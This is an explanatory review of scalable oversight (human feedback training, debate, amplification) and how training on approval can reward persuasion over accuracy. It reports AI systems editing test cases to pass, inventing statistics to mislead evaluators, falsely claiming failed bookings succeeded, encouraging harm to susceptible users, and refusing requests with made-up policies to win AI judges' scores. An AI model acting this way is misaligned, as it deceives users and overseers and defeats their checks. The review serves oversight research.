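# Auditable argument as a precondition for human oversight of AI reasoning

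## Where human judgment enters AI oversight, and what the argument claims

Scalable oversight is a family of methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check unaided. The term also refers to the problem these methods address, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training when human judges have limited skill and time. Developers train a system by rewarding some of its outputs over others, and for many tasks the reward starts with someone reading the output and deciding how good it is. This stops working when the reader can't tell good work from bad, as with a proof thousands of pages long, or a research paper on work that took a machine twelve hours and would have taken a person two weeks.

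The proposed methods get around this by having AI systems help the person judge, often by giving reasons. The judge is whoever gives the verdict on an answer or argument, and can be a model trained to imitate human judges. One argument about AI safety is that if emotion or rhetoric moves judges more than merit does, training on their verdicts rewards systems for persuading judges rather than informing them, and the supervision can fail without anybody noticing. On this view, AI systems should win judges over only with auditable arguments, whose steps the judge can check, alone or with help the judge has reason to trust. The strongest version would ban AI systems from all non-rational persuasion, which is changing someone's belief by means other than giving them reasons that bear on whether it is true. The ban would apply even when the resulting belief is correct.

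Some training needs no judge. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training, the stages after a language model has learned to predict text, into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, as it can in much of mathematics and coding. AI systems can still cheat these checks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of systems that edit the test cases for their code so that the tests always pass. But flattery and intimidation have no effect on a test suite. The argument concerns the remaining tasks, where the reward depends on a judge's assessment of the output. How that assessment is used in training varies considerably between methods.

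### Human feedback training

Human feedback training means training a system to produce answers that people, or a model fitted to people's choices, rate highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to video games and simulated robots. They were interested in tasks, such as a backflip, where success is easy to recognise but a reward is hard to write down. A contractor read one or two sentences about the task, watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip of each pair, usually within three to five seconds. The contractor could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them, and declined pairs were dropped from the data. Teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time.

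With language models, people compare written answers instead of clips. In Lambert's account of the basic recipe, developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score new answers. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Christiano and colleagues needed human judgments on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the game or simulator, and the reward model supplied the rewards for training.

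The usual way to fit a reward model is the Bradley–Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a judge picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A leads by one point and 95% if A leads by three. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

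Each record in the data holds a prompt, the answer that won and the answer that lost, but not the reason for the choice. The fitted score therefore reflects whatever aspects of the answers the judge used, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but judges pick the more confident one 70% of the time. The fitted scores will differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if judges picked that answer 70% of the time because it cited better evidence. The last stage of training then pushes the language model towards whatever produced the gap. The example is realistic because a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a general weakness of preference data.

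Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, so the predicted chance of a choice never rises above 95%, however large the gap between the two scores. Random mistakes favour no particular sort of answer, so with enough comparisons they add noise to the scores without biasing them. But a judge's preference for confident prose pushes the scores in the same direction every time, and the formula has no term for that.

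Developers now often use a language model as the judge. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and one from a leading model less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are high-noise and low-bias, while synthetic data are low-noise and high-bias. If that is right, using a model as the judge replaces scattered errors with consistent ones, which the model being trained can learn to exploit. Rubrics partly record why an answer won. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for a single prompt, that a model uses to check the answer. But criteria can reward style as well as substance. One rubric that Lambert prints, for a request about museum artefacts, includes engaging language that stimulates curiosity as a criterion.

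The formula shows that the method cannot by itself distinguish persuasion from accuracy. Nothing so far shows that real training runs reward persuasion over accuracy, or how strongly; that would have to be tested by experiment.

### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. The judge assesses the arguments and leaves the underlying task alone, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) puts the difference. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game with five steps:

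1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice answers that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start and could not have listed every consideration, but each reply raises the fact that matters most at that point. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

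The verdict in step 4 is the reward. Because human time is limited here too, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. This brings back the reward model, which gives no reasons for its judgments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise treats debate as a way to get better reward labels from a judge weaker than the system being trained. After training, the developer can drop the debates and use only the answer from step 2, because the debates have already shaped how the system tends to answer.

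The argument depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does hold, they hope that both agents will try to tell the truth "in the most convincing manner possible" at every equilibrium of the game, meaning every state in which neither agent could do better by changing its strategy alone.

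Irving and colleagues hope that debating agents will convince judges by revealing subtle arguments and counterpoints rather than through "misleading salesmanship". They concede, even in a section heading, that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous, but they argue that the obvious fixes make things worse. If the developer rewarded both agents whenever both seemed honest, the agents could agree on a consistent pair of lies and both collect the reward, because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance. The protection has to come from an opponent who gains by exposing the deception. Buhl and colleagues report that experiments testing this protection with human and model judges have had mixed results so far.

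Irving and colleagues describe a case in which emotion could sway the judge despite the opponent's rebuttal. Bob makes two points, one emotionally convincing and the other less so. Alice shows that the less convincing point was misleading. Under the rules Alice should win, because a short debate can stand in for a long one only if refuting a single point is enough. But the judge may still be swayed by Bob's other point and rule for him, so they suggest giving the judge explicit instructions. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and propose majority votes, better selection of judges and training. One study they cite on belief bias found that strong negative emotion was associated with less of it, so not all of that evidence counts against emotion.

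The mathematical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge working alone can settle only problems in the class P, roughly those with a fast solution. A judge who checks a single answer from a stronger system can reach NP, the problems whose solutions are fast to verify. With a debate of many rounds and perfect play on both sides, the same judge can reach PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. If Bob disagrees, she must state a count for each half of the range, and Bob names the half he thinks is wrong. They keep halving the range until they differ about one number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. With a little arithmetic, the judge has in effect checked a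 calculation far too large for the judge to carry out. However, the judge in the theorem is an algorithm, which the mathematician may choose to suit the problem. It applies a fixed procedure, so a moving story has no effect unless the procedure allows for it. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy only. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions the model on other grounds. It observes that early work treated the human as able to solve only problems in P, and suggests that an AI's real advantage may lie more in having learned facts that people have not. Under either model, the proofs cover a judge with limited abilities and do not address the separate problem of a judge who responds to the wrong things.

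### Amplification

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, the person combines the results into an answer, and a model learns from that answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Nobody can judge at a glance which is better, and waiting to see how the city fares would take about ten years. But a person can ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what might go wrong with each. Each of these questions can be split further. For example, the question about cost can be split into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much risk to accept, and Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn those in the process.

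The training loop has four parts, which run at the same time. A person answers sample questions with the help of several copies of the current model, and the researchers record each of the person's decisions about which subquestions to ask and what to conclude from the replies. A second model learns to predict those decisions, which saves the person's time. That predictor then works with copies of the main model to answer many more questions. The main model learns to give the same answers directly, without splitting the questions up. At the start it answers at random and is no help. As it improves, the team of person and copies improves too and stays a little ahead, so the main model always has better answers to imitate.

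In its original form, amplification trains by imitation and, as Christiano and colleagues stress, uses no external reward function. Persuasion can still distort what the models learn. Suppose an assistant answering a subquestion about safety describes a single bus crash in vivid detail, and the person gives safety more weight than the evidence supports. The predictor learns to react to vivid detail in the same way, and the main model learns the lopsided conclusions that result. The models copy the error, but no step in the loop gives an assistant a higher score for describing the crash vividly. Amplification therefore, unlike human feedback training and debate, puts no pressure on assistants to find the descriptions that sway people most.

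The claim that all three methods depend on their judges in the same way therefore needs qualifying. All three inherit a judge's mistakes, but only a method that rewards favourable verdicts also rewards the system for finding those mistakes. Amplification may not remain exempt, since Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications developers would learn a reward function from the team's answers and train the model to maximise it, which would restore the incentive to win favourable verdicts. They were aware of the general danger, and one reason they give for wanting a better training signal is that an agent trained to maximise reported satisfaction might manipulate users into giving high ratings.

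Their experiments cannot settle how much human error would get through, because no human took part. The researchers used five small computational tasks, including finding the shortest path through a network, and wrote a program to split the problems into smaller ones. The model learned nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. The results also don't show what would sway people while they did so.

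### Errors that spread and errors that cancel

Small flaws in judgment can have large effects when a method chains many judgments. Suppose an answer depends on thirty judgments, each 98% reliable, with independent errors, and any one mistake spoils the result. The chance that all thirty are right is 0.98^30, or about 55%. Errors compound in the same way in amplification whenever the final answer needs every subanswer.

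Debate, in which the judge rules on only one disputed point, is safer only if nobody can choose that point. A dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses would try to place the lie where the judge will get it wrong. By the same arithmetic, there is a 45% chance that at least one of thirty possible points is such a place. Training gives a debater a strong incentive to find such a point, which a person checking at random would usually miss.

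Adding judges is the natural remedy, and it works well when their errors are independent. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is correct about 90% of the time. If one appeal sways them all, they vote the same way and the panel is no more accurate than a single judge. Intermediate cases are more realistic. Suppose a moving appeal persuades the whole panel to choose the wrong answer on one question in five. The panel's accuracy then drops from 90% to 72%, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 80%.

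Buhl and colleagues also distinguish random from systematic errors by judges in their safety case sketch from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs sets out what a company would have to show to trust an AI research assistant trained by debate. They write that random errors should cancel out over the course of training, but that systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on human biases or emotions, should not.

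The sketch therefore lists good human input as a separate condition, alongside two others. One is evidence that the debaters have not held back strategies that would earn a high reward. The other is a form of debate that defeats obfuscated arguments, which contain a false step that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can feasibly locate. According to UK AISI's post summarizing the sketch, debate combined with these three conditions solves outer alignment, the task of setting a training goal that matches what the developers want.

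The condition has to be stated separately because the theory is meant to show that a short debate gives the same result as an impossibly long one, in which every argument and counterargument is heard and a judge rules on each line of dispute. If the judges are biased, the long debate has the same bias, and even a perfect short debate will reproduce it. Better rules for the short debate can't fix this unless they also change what the judges have to rule on. Buhl and colleagues suggest one such change, which is to let debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

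Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the whole case. Developers could run trial debates and compare the verdicts with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but success there might not carry over to questions without known answers. For those questions, developers could look for familiar biases but would miss unfamiliar ones. It is also unclear how low the rate of systematic error would have to be. If a model stands in for the human judges, someone must separately show that it imitates them accurately. These problems arise even in a setting chosen partly because it makes judging easier. The assistant works on technical questions about AI research that exclude value judgments, and Buhl and colleagues think moral and emotional bias is less likely there. A system that advises people on medicine, money or politics would not have this advantage.

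### The argument in numbered form

With the three methods laid out, the argument can take a more exact shape:

1. On tasks that neither a program nor an unaided person can check, developers rely on judges' verdicts to train AI systems and to check them.
2. Those verdicts lead towards true answers only so far as the things that move judges go together with truth.
3. Emotional and rhetorical appeals can move judges whether or not the claim they support is true.
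4. Where training rewards favourable verdicts, it rewards any appeal that wins them. Where training copies judges' decisions, it copies the effect of the appeal.
5. Larger panels, opposing debaters and better instructions do not reliably remove that effect.
6. So oversight of this kind is reliable only if AI systems win judges over through auditable arguments.

Premises 1 and 2 describe how the methods work, and the people who design those methods would mostly agree with them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), for instance, states that the usual feedback methods depend on people judging outputs accurately. Premise 3 is a claim about psychology, and its strength depends on how often the most effective appeals are also misleading. Premise 4 needs both of its halves because of amplification. A supporter of debate would object to premise 5, since the opponent's purpose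 is to show the judge when an appeal goes beyond the evidence.

The argument is meant to support a rule commonly called the principle of legibility. The principle has no standard text, but it holds that an AI system should change what people believe only by giving them reasons they can follow and check. Legibility depends on both the output and the judge, since a proof may be legible only to a mathematician. It doesn't guarantee truth, because a judge can follow an argument easily and still miss a false premise.

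The strict conclusion is that AI systems should never use non-rational persuasion on anyone, even to bring people to a true belief. The weaker conclusion applies only when a judge's verdict is used to train or check an AI system. In those cases, the system should rely on auditable arguments, and developers should measure and limit the influence of anything else on the verdict. In other cases, the weaker conclusion leaves non-rational influence to other rules, such as those against deception and manipulation. Manipulation usually means influence that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning, though the exact definition is disputed.

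Premise 6 is about oversight, but the strict ban reaches well beyond oversight, so it needs further support. Part of that support could be that an exchange can do harm even when its verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which a debater must report a long series of probabilities and an opponent may challenge any of them. Many slightly different reports are accurate enough to survive a challenge. A debater can therefore win with the right verdict while choosing, from the acceptable reports, those that convey something about an unrelated matter, and these small choices add up over many rounds. The model includes no humans or emotion, but it does show that a rule based only on whether the conclusion was true would miss part of what an argument can do to its reader.

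The two conclusions give different results in ordinary cases. Suppose a health assistant is trying to convince a smoker that smoking is likely to shorten his life, which is true, and a story about his daughter's wedding works better than the mortality figures. The strict ban forbids the story, while the weaker norm forbids it only if his reaction will be used as a rating in training, and otherwise leaves the question to the rules on manipulation.

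## How training on approval can reward persuasion over accuracy

Training on human feedback makes the kinds of answers that score well more common, so it can produce persuasive answers even if developers don't ask for them. If rhetoric raises scores, the system will use more of it, even if its answers become no more accurate. The size of this effect depends on how much judges reward rhetoric and correctness, and on how hard each is for the system to produce.

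### An example with assumed approval rates

Take a judge with the approval rates below. The numbers are made up, but they show how the two incentives compete.

| | Plain answer | Rhetorical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong | 30% | 65% |

The judge approves correct answers more often than wrong ones in both styles. Suppose half the answers in each style are correct. Given 100 correct and 100 wrong plain answers, the judge approves 70 of the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones, so an approved plain answer is 70% likely to be correct. With rhetorical answers, the judge approves 85 of the correct ones and 65 of the wrong ones, so an approved answer is only about 57% likely to be correct. The judge's overall error rate, counting both wrong answers approved and correct answers rejected, rises from 30% for plain answers to 40% for rhetorical ones.

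Rhetoric raises approval of a wrong answer by 35 points, and correctness raises approval of a plain answer by 40. Because these gains are so close, training is likely to reinforce whichever is easier to achieve. A system can adopt a confident tone on every topic at once, but getting more answers right may take knowledge or reasoning that it lacks. A system that writes plainly and is right half the time gets approval 50% of the time. Switching to rhetoric, with no gain in accuracy, raises that to 75%, while answering every question correctly in plain prose would raise it only to 70%.

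Training still rewards accuracy, since the best strategy is to be both correct and rhetorical, but it rewards accuracy less once the system has switched to the rhetorical style. A correct answer then earns only 20 points more than a wrong one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general condition for training to spread a bad trait. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for human feedback training.) The trait they study is sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In their idealised version of training, the probability of each answer grows in proportion to exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes. Let p be the share of answers that had the trait before training, m₁ the average of exp(βr) among those answers, and m₀ the average among the rest.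 The share then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

The share of answers with a trait rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If m₁ is twice m₀, a trait found in half the answers spreads to two thirds of them, while a trait found in 1% spreads only to about 2%. Because of the exponential, the highest scores count most when training optimizes strongly for the score, so a trait that lowers the average score can still spread if a few answers with it score extremely well.

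The condition also shows that a reward model need not favour sycophancy even if judges usually prefer it. Suppose judges choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The preference formula uses log-odds, so the first nine pairings contribute about 3.6 in total and the tenth about −4.6. The sum is negative, so the fitted scores favour correction on average.

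Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, and for each they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the best-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and picking from a larger number increased it further. On the other prompts, the same procedure made sycophancy rarer. So selecting for approval favoured accuracy in most cases, at least on questions with settled factual answers.

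### A test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early direct test on people. The study compared small language models on two tasks, before and after training on human feedback. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

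For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other was trained on data from ChatbotArena, where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because each evaluator in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct in any of the three set-ups, but it did change the evaluators' verdicts.

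| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first set-up, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's code in the programming task.

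The trained model misled evaluators by inventing statistics, quoting selectively from the passage and keeping its arguments consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In programming, the trained model wrote more tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program. Very little of what misled the evaluators was emotional, and a rule against emotional appeals would have caught none of these tactics. A rule requiring arguments that the judge can check might have caught some of them, but the evaluators were misled even though they had the passage and ran tests.

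The study's main claim, that all this comes from ordinary training practice, has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training on the reading task had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, to 482. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. In the programming task, the cuts affected about a third of the problem descriptions.

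Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward model, using a newer model and the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific set-up or the full programming experiment. They also report the original researchers' reply that they limited the information by design because real evaluators can't read everything either.

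The human results are still evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing to careful people, but only weak evidence of how often this happens in normal training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. Together with the 72% result, this suggests that a system will often learn to answer correctly if it has the information it needs and the reward distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

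### Training on user satisfaction

The argument is stronger where the approval comes from users, who often see less than the system does. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated shop in which an assistant could see product details and the shopper could see only prices. It measured how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted. When the assistant's data showed that the feature was missing, training for immediate satisfaction raised the rate of these false claims from 12% to 68%. When the data didn't cover the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 21% to 84.5%. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating.

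The same training increased four kinds of misleading language, and Liang and colleagues estimated how much each harmed people's choices. Empty rhetoric, meaning fluent language without content, rose by about 40% but had no measurable effect on choices. Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. It rose by about 58%, and each instance did nearly twice as much harm as before. Claims made without evidence rose by about 56% and also led to worse choices, though each did less harm than an instance of paltering. All four kinds also increased on two broader sets of questions, but only by around 4–10%.

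In the approval-rate example, a change of style left accuracy unchanged, which may be too optimistic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11 points on prompts that included a user's belief. The models were trained for warmth directly rather than on approval, but if judges approve of warmth, training on their approval could cause the same errors.

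Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). When its booking tool failed, the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rated encouragement highly. When only 2% of users were susceptible in this way, it learned to recognise them and treat the others normally.

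Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training barely changed the behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These results depend on how realistic the simulated ratings are, and the researchers describe some as plausible only for certain minorities of users.

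There is also a well-documented case from a real product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small user trial looked good because the users liked the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, since they were one of several changes, but the case shows that approval can distort a developer's tests as well as its training when both rely on whether users are pleased.

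Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models, using three tests. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the other five, it made no difference or lowered the score. Before preference tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Most of it came from predicting text and from instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

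This fits the condition that Shapira and colleagues derived, under which training on approval can either increase or decrease sycophancy. It is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that sycophancy comes mainly from approval. Two of the study's own findings suggest that approval may still contribute. In all three models' preference data, the preferred answers showed more internal signs of sycophancy than the rejected ones. Also, many of the example answers used in instruction tuning were written by larger models that had themselves been through preference tuning, so those answers may have passed on some of its effect, which Yang and colleagues could not measure. They also studied only fairly small models, and sycophancy is only one way an answer can win approval without being true.

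### AI judges

Language models now supply much of the feedback used in training, and the hope is that they are harder to sway than tired people. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tests seven persuasion techniques on AI judges, including flattery, appeals to pity, claims of authority and claims that most people agree. It concludes that these techniques can systematically bias the judges. For example, signs of expertise can raise an answer's score above what its content deserves.

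However, emotive language doesn't always work in the speaker's favour. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had language models play jurors who read emotional statements from defendants in controversial criminal cases. The models' early impressions tended to stick, and a statement could help or hurt the defendant. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who relies on such judges, but less so for training, which reinforces whichever appeals work.

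Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used one strong model as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and then trained other models to get high scores from the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first. The models trained with these judges soon got higher and higher scores from them but lower scores from the strong model. Other judges reasoned before scoring, and the models trained with them got very high scores from the strong model too.

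The trained models won approval by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and adding a note that judged the refusal appropriate. The strong model acting as judge approved these responses despite explicit instructions to guard against outputs designed to win high scores. In a creative writing test with a different AI judge, a small model using this method won about 90% of its comparisons and ranked above several leading models of the time. Few human readers would prefer a refusal to the story they had asked for. Using a seemingly better judge had led training to exploit a less obvious weakness, which other AI judges shared.

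AI judges also contradict themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave AI judges every pair from a set of six answers, in both orders, and counted how often swapping the order changed the verdict. Even the best models tested had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. People were also inconsistent, on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. Using panels of AI judges improved results by up to 15%. Having a judge write its own criteria first reduced inconsistency within pairs by 16%, more than longer reasoning did.

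Judges can be consistent without being accurate, as a judge who always gave in to claims of authority would be. A gain from panels also doesn't show that the judges should confer. Judges who read each other's reasons no longer err independently, so discussion could make verdicts both less stable and less accurate. It could also bring out a flaw that only one judge had noticed. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* can't help decide between these possibilities, because its simulated jurors never deliberate.

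### When judges can check the answer

Training on approval also rewards clarity and truth, which is why human feedback produces useful systems. The argument therefore depends heavily on the condition in its first premise that judges cannot readily check the answers they rate.

The approval-rate example shows how much depends on the judge's ability to check answers. Suppose the judge can tell for certain whether half of the answers are correct, approves or rejects those accordingly, and rates the other half as before. Rhetoric now adds only 17.5 points to the approval rate of a wrong answer, while correctness adds 70 points to that of a plain one. A system that is right half the time and rhetorical wins approval 62.5% of the time, and one that is always right and plain wins it 85% of the time. Without any checks, the first system won approval more often. Rhetoric still raises approval of the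 answers nobody checks, but accuracy now raises overall approval much more.

The condition holds when the judge lacks the information, time or skill needed for a check. The shopper saw only prices, and the traveller couldn't see that the booking had failed. Other judges may have only three minutes for a long passage, or face a proof that only a few specialists can follow. Sometimes the relevant facts don't exist yet because the advice hasn't had its effect. *RLHS* (2025) tested a remedy for this last problem by showing evaluators simulated outcomes before they gave ratings. Systems trained on those ratings brought users more real benefit than systems trained on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which has two advocates argue against each other before an AI judge, concentrates on hard legal questions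 because persuasion matters most there.

The condition doesn't hold for a formula that the user can test in a spreadsheet, or a quotation that the user can look up. But an easy check only catches errors in what it covers. The evaluators in the programming study ran a few simple tests, and training had already favoured code that passes simple tests. Checks work better when the system can't learn in advance what they will cover. The results also have to affect the reward. If a developer checks answers after training, but trains on a reward model fitted to unchecked ratings, the incentive stays the same.

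### Selected habits and intentions

This can all happen without any intent to mislead. Wen and colleagues call their effect "unintended", meaning unintended by the developers. Their reading task makes intent by the model unlikely too, because a model that has never seen the relevant part of a passage lacks the information to tell that its answer is wrong. It can only have learned that arguments with statistics score well.

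The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting deliberately flawed code from a model that another team had trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on the researchers' own model. Detectors built for planned deception may therefore miss persuasive habits that nobody planned, though a detector's failure doesn't prove that there was nothing to detect.

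The shop assistant is a harder case because the information was available to the model. Liang and colleagues estimated what the model believed from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After training, its claims depended much less on those beliefs. Training had affected its reporting more than its understanding of the products. They describe this as indifference to truth, which is a weaker charge than lying because a liar still relies on the truth to say the opposite. Training could produce this indifference just by making the model more likely to say yes.

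Training on approval could even teach a model to target susceptible users. Encouragement earned approval only when the conversation showed signs that the user was gullible, so training would tie the encouragement to those signs, whether or not the model planned it. When Williams and colleagues gave their models a hidden space to reason in, they found some passages that looked like deliberate strategy, but more often the models gave reasons why the harmful advice was good for the user.

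The remedy depends on whether the system aims to mislead. If persuasion is just a habit produced by training on approval, developers can weaken it by changing what judges see and reward, and searching the system's reasoning for a plan to deceive may find nothing. If the system does aim to mislead, it has a reason to behave well whenever it expects a check, so occasional checks may only teach it when to be careful.

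## Which appeals change people's minds, and how accurate they are

Premise 3 of the argument is that emotional and rhetorical appeals can move judges whether or not the claim is true. Experiments on persuasion by AI systems give this premise some support. They also suggest that apparent evidence usually changes beliefs more than emotion does, that much of this evidence is false, and that people are bad at telling which parts are false.

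### Consultants who challenged a model's answers

The study closest to oversight took place at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. Consultants used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, summarises "GenAI as a Power Persuader", by Kate Kellogg, Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and three co-authors. The study involved 244 consultants (Stackpole, 2026, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*). Walsh describes an analysis of 4,339 prompts and the 72 consultants who tried to check the model's output.

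When a consultant questioned a recommendation, the model first added statistics and other information supporting its original answer. If the consultant pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised more effort, but kept the same conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport. The emotional tactics were fairly mild, such as telling consultants that their assessment was correct and writing "we" as if they were partners. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large volumes of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm people into overriding their own expert judgment.

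Questioning a system can be an unreliable way for a judge to check it, because the replies may just be more arguments for the same conclusion. But these accounts list the tactics and don't show how often each one worked, or how consultants would have done with a model that answered plainly. The flood of data may have persuaded them more or less than the flattery did. Stephen Downes points out that the model is old and doubts that the task had a correct answer. If it had none, a model that stood by its recommendation was not necessarily misleading anyone.

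### Political conversations and the number of claims

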